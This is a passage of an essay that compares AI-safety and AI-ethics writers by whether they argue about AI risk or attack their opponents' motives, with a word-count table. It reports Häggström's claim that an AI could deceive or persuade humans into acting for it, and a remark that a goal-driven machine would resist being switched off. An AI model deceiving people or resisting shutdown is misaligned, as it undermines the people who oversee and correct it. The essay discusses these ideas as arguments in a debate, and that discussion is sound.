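Sorting can also show whether the safety side keeps to its own standard. The table gives rough word counts for three of the safety side's texts, excluding passages on other subjects.

| Text | Words on whether, or why, AI is dangerous | Words on opponents' motives, psychology or honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's statement | 0 | 0 |
| Häggström's essay | about 1,940 | about 440 |
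| Brennan's essay | 67 | at least 89 |

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is a proposal that takes the risk of extinction for granted. It accuses nobody, but it gives no argument for that premise, and in that respect it is no better than the DAIR statement.

Häggström does argue about the premises, at more than four times the length of his remarks about his opponents. He argues, for example, that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so it would be bizarre if nothing more capable were possible. He also rejects the view that a program without a body can't do much harm, because it could deceive or persuade humans into acting for it, and he cites early signs of such behaviour in GPT-4.

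His speculation about ethicists would fail the disinterested-person test, as *The AI Con*'s remarks about white men do. Alongside his point about privileged and marginalized groups, he cites a colleague's recollection that a small percentage of AI professionals think the world would be fairer if everyone died. Even if that is accurate, it is not evidence about Gebru, Torres or Bender. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology", which fairly describes much of their article but leaves out their argument about testing.

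Häggström's psychological argument has one use. In the remark he quotes, Meredith Whittaker calls existential risk a ghost story without giving a reason, so anyone impressed by it is relying on her judgement. A reader may then ask what shaped that judgement, just as they may with a company head's. But Häggström would need evidence about Whittaker, and he offers only a theory about ethicists in general.

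Brennan calls TESCREALism "a personal issue" for Torres, says that a misreading is "convenient" for Torres's case, and ends by tracing the whole critique to a rejection of technological progress. These charges about motive and ideology take up more words than the short passage on why a misaligned machine might kill us, but that comparison makes the essay look worse than it is. Most of the essay gives reasoned answers to what Torres says about thought experiments, nuclear war and future generations. Brennan was asking whether the TESCREAL label is useful, and an essay on that question, like a history of AGI, need not settle how dangerous AGI is. But Brennan can't fairly fault Torres for explaining opponents by their ideology and then do the same at the end of the essay.

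### Which motive passages count as reasons

Some of the ethics writers' remarks about motive deserve credit because they answer people who offered only their word. Examples are Margaret Mitchell's comment that the pause letter suited FLI's supporters and the DAIR statement's objection to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley. The DAIR objection gives lawmakers a reason to seek other advisers and readers a reason to be a little less impressed by the signatures, but it is no reason to think that a capable machine would be easy to control. So even on the most generous view, the statement's 137 words on motive add nothing to its count of premise arguments.

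Hanna and Bender's complaint that OpenAI would not describe its training data deserves the most credit. It identifies what a company with a stake in the claim had withheld and explains why that mattered to the claim. *The AI Con* is weaker on the estimates of doom given by Schumer's guests. The guests offered only their word for these estimates, so Bender and Hanna were entitled to suggest that powerful people enjoy seeing themselves as heroes. But they needed some sign that the guests would have given the same numbers whatever the evidence, and vanity can't explain all the answers, which ranged from 0 to 90 per cent.

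Gebru and Torres's history of who knew and funded whom can help readers judge how much weight to give agreement about AI risk, although they don't emphasise this use. If many of the people who warn about AI came to the idea through the same blogs, conferences and donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, just as ten witnesses who learned a story from the same person add little to the testimony of one. That is a good reply to anyone who cites the number of signatures as evidence, but it does not apply to Hinton or Bengio, who came to the worry late and from outside that circle.

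The history of eugenics does not help in this way, and neither does the DAIR statement's account of posthumans in space. They may give a reader reason to avoid the people involved, but they do not show whether their judgment about machines is poor. Carlsmith's six premises do not depend on anyone's character. If David Wood has described Becker's book correctly, Becker sets aside Bostrom's warnings because of what Bostrom has said about race. That would be a clear case of the genetic fallacy, because someone can be wrong about race and still be right that a machine with a goal would resist being switched off.
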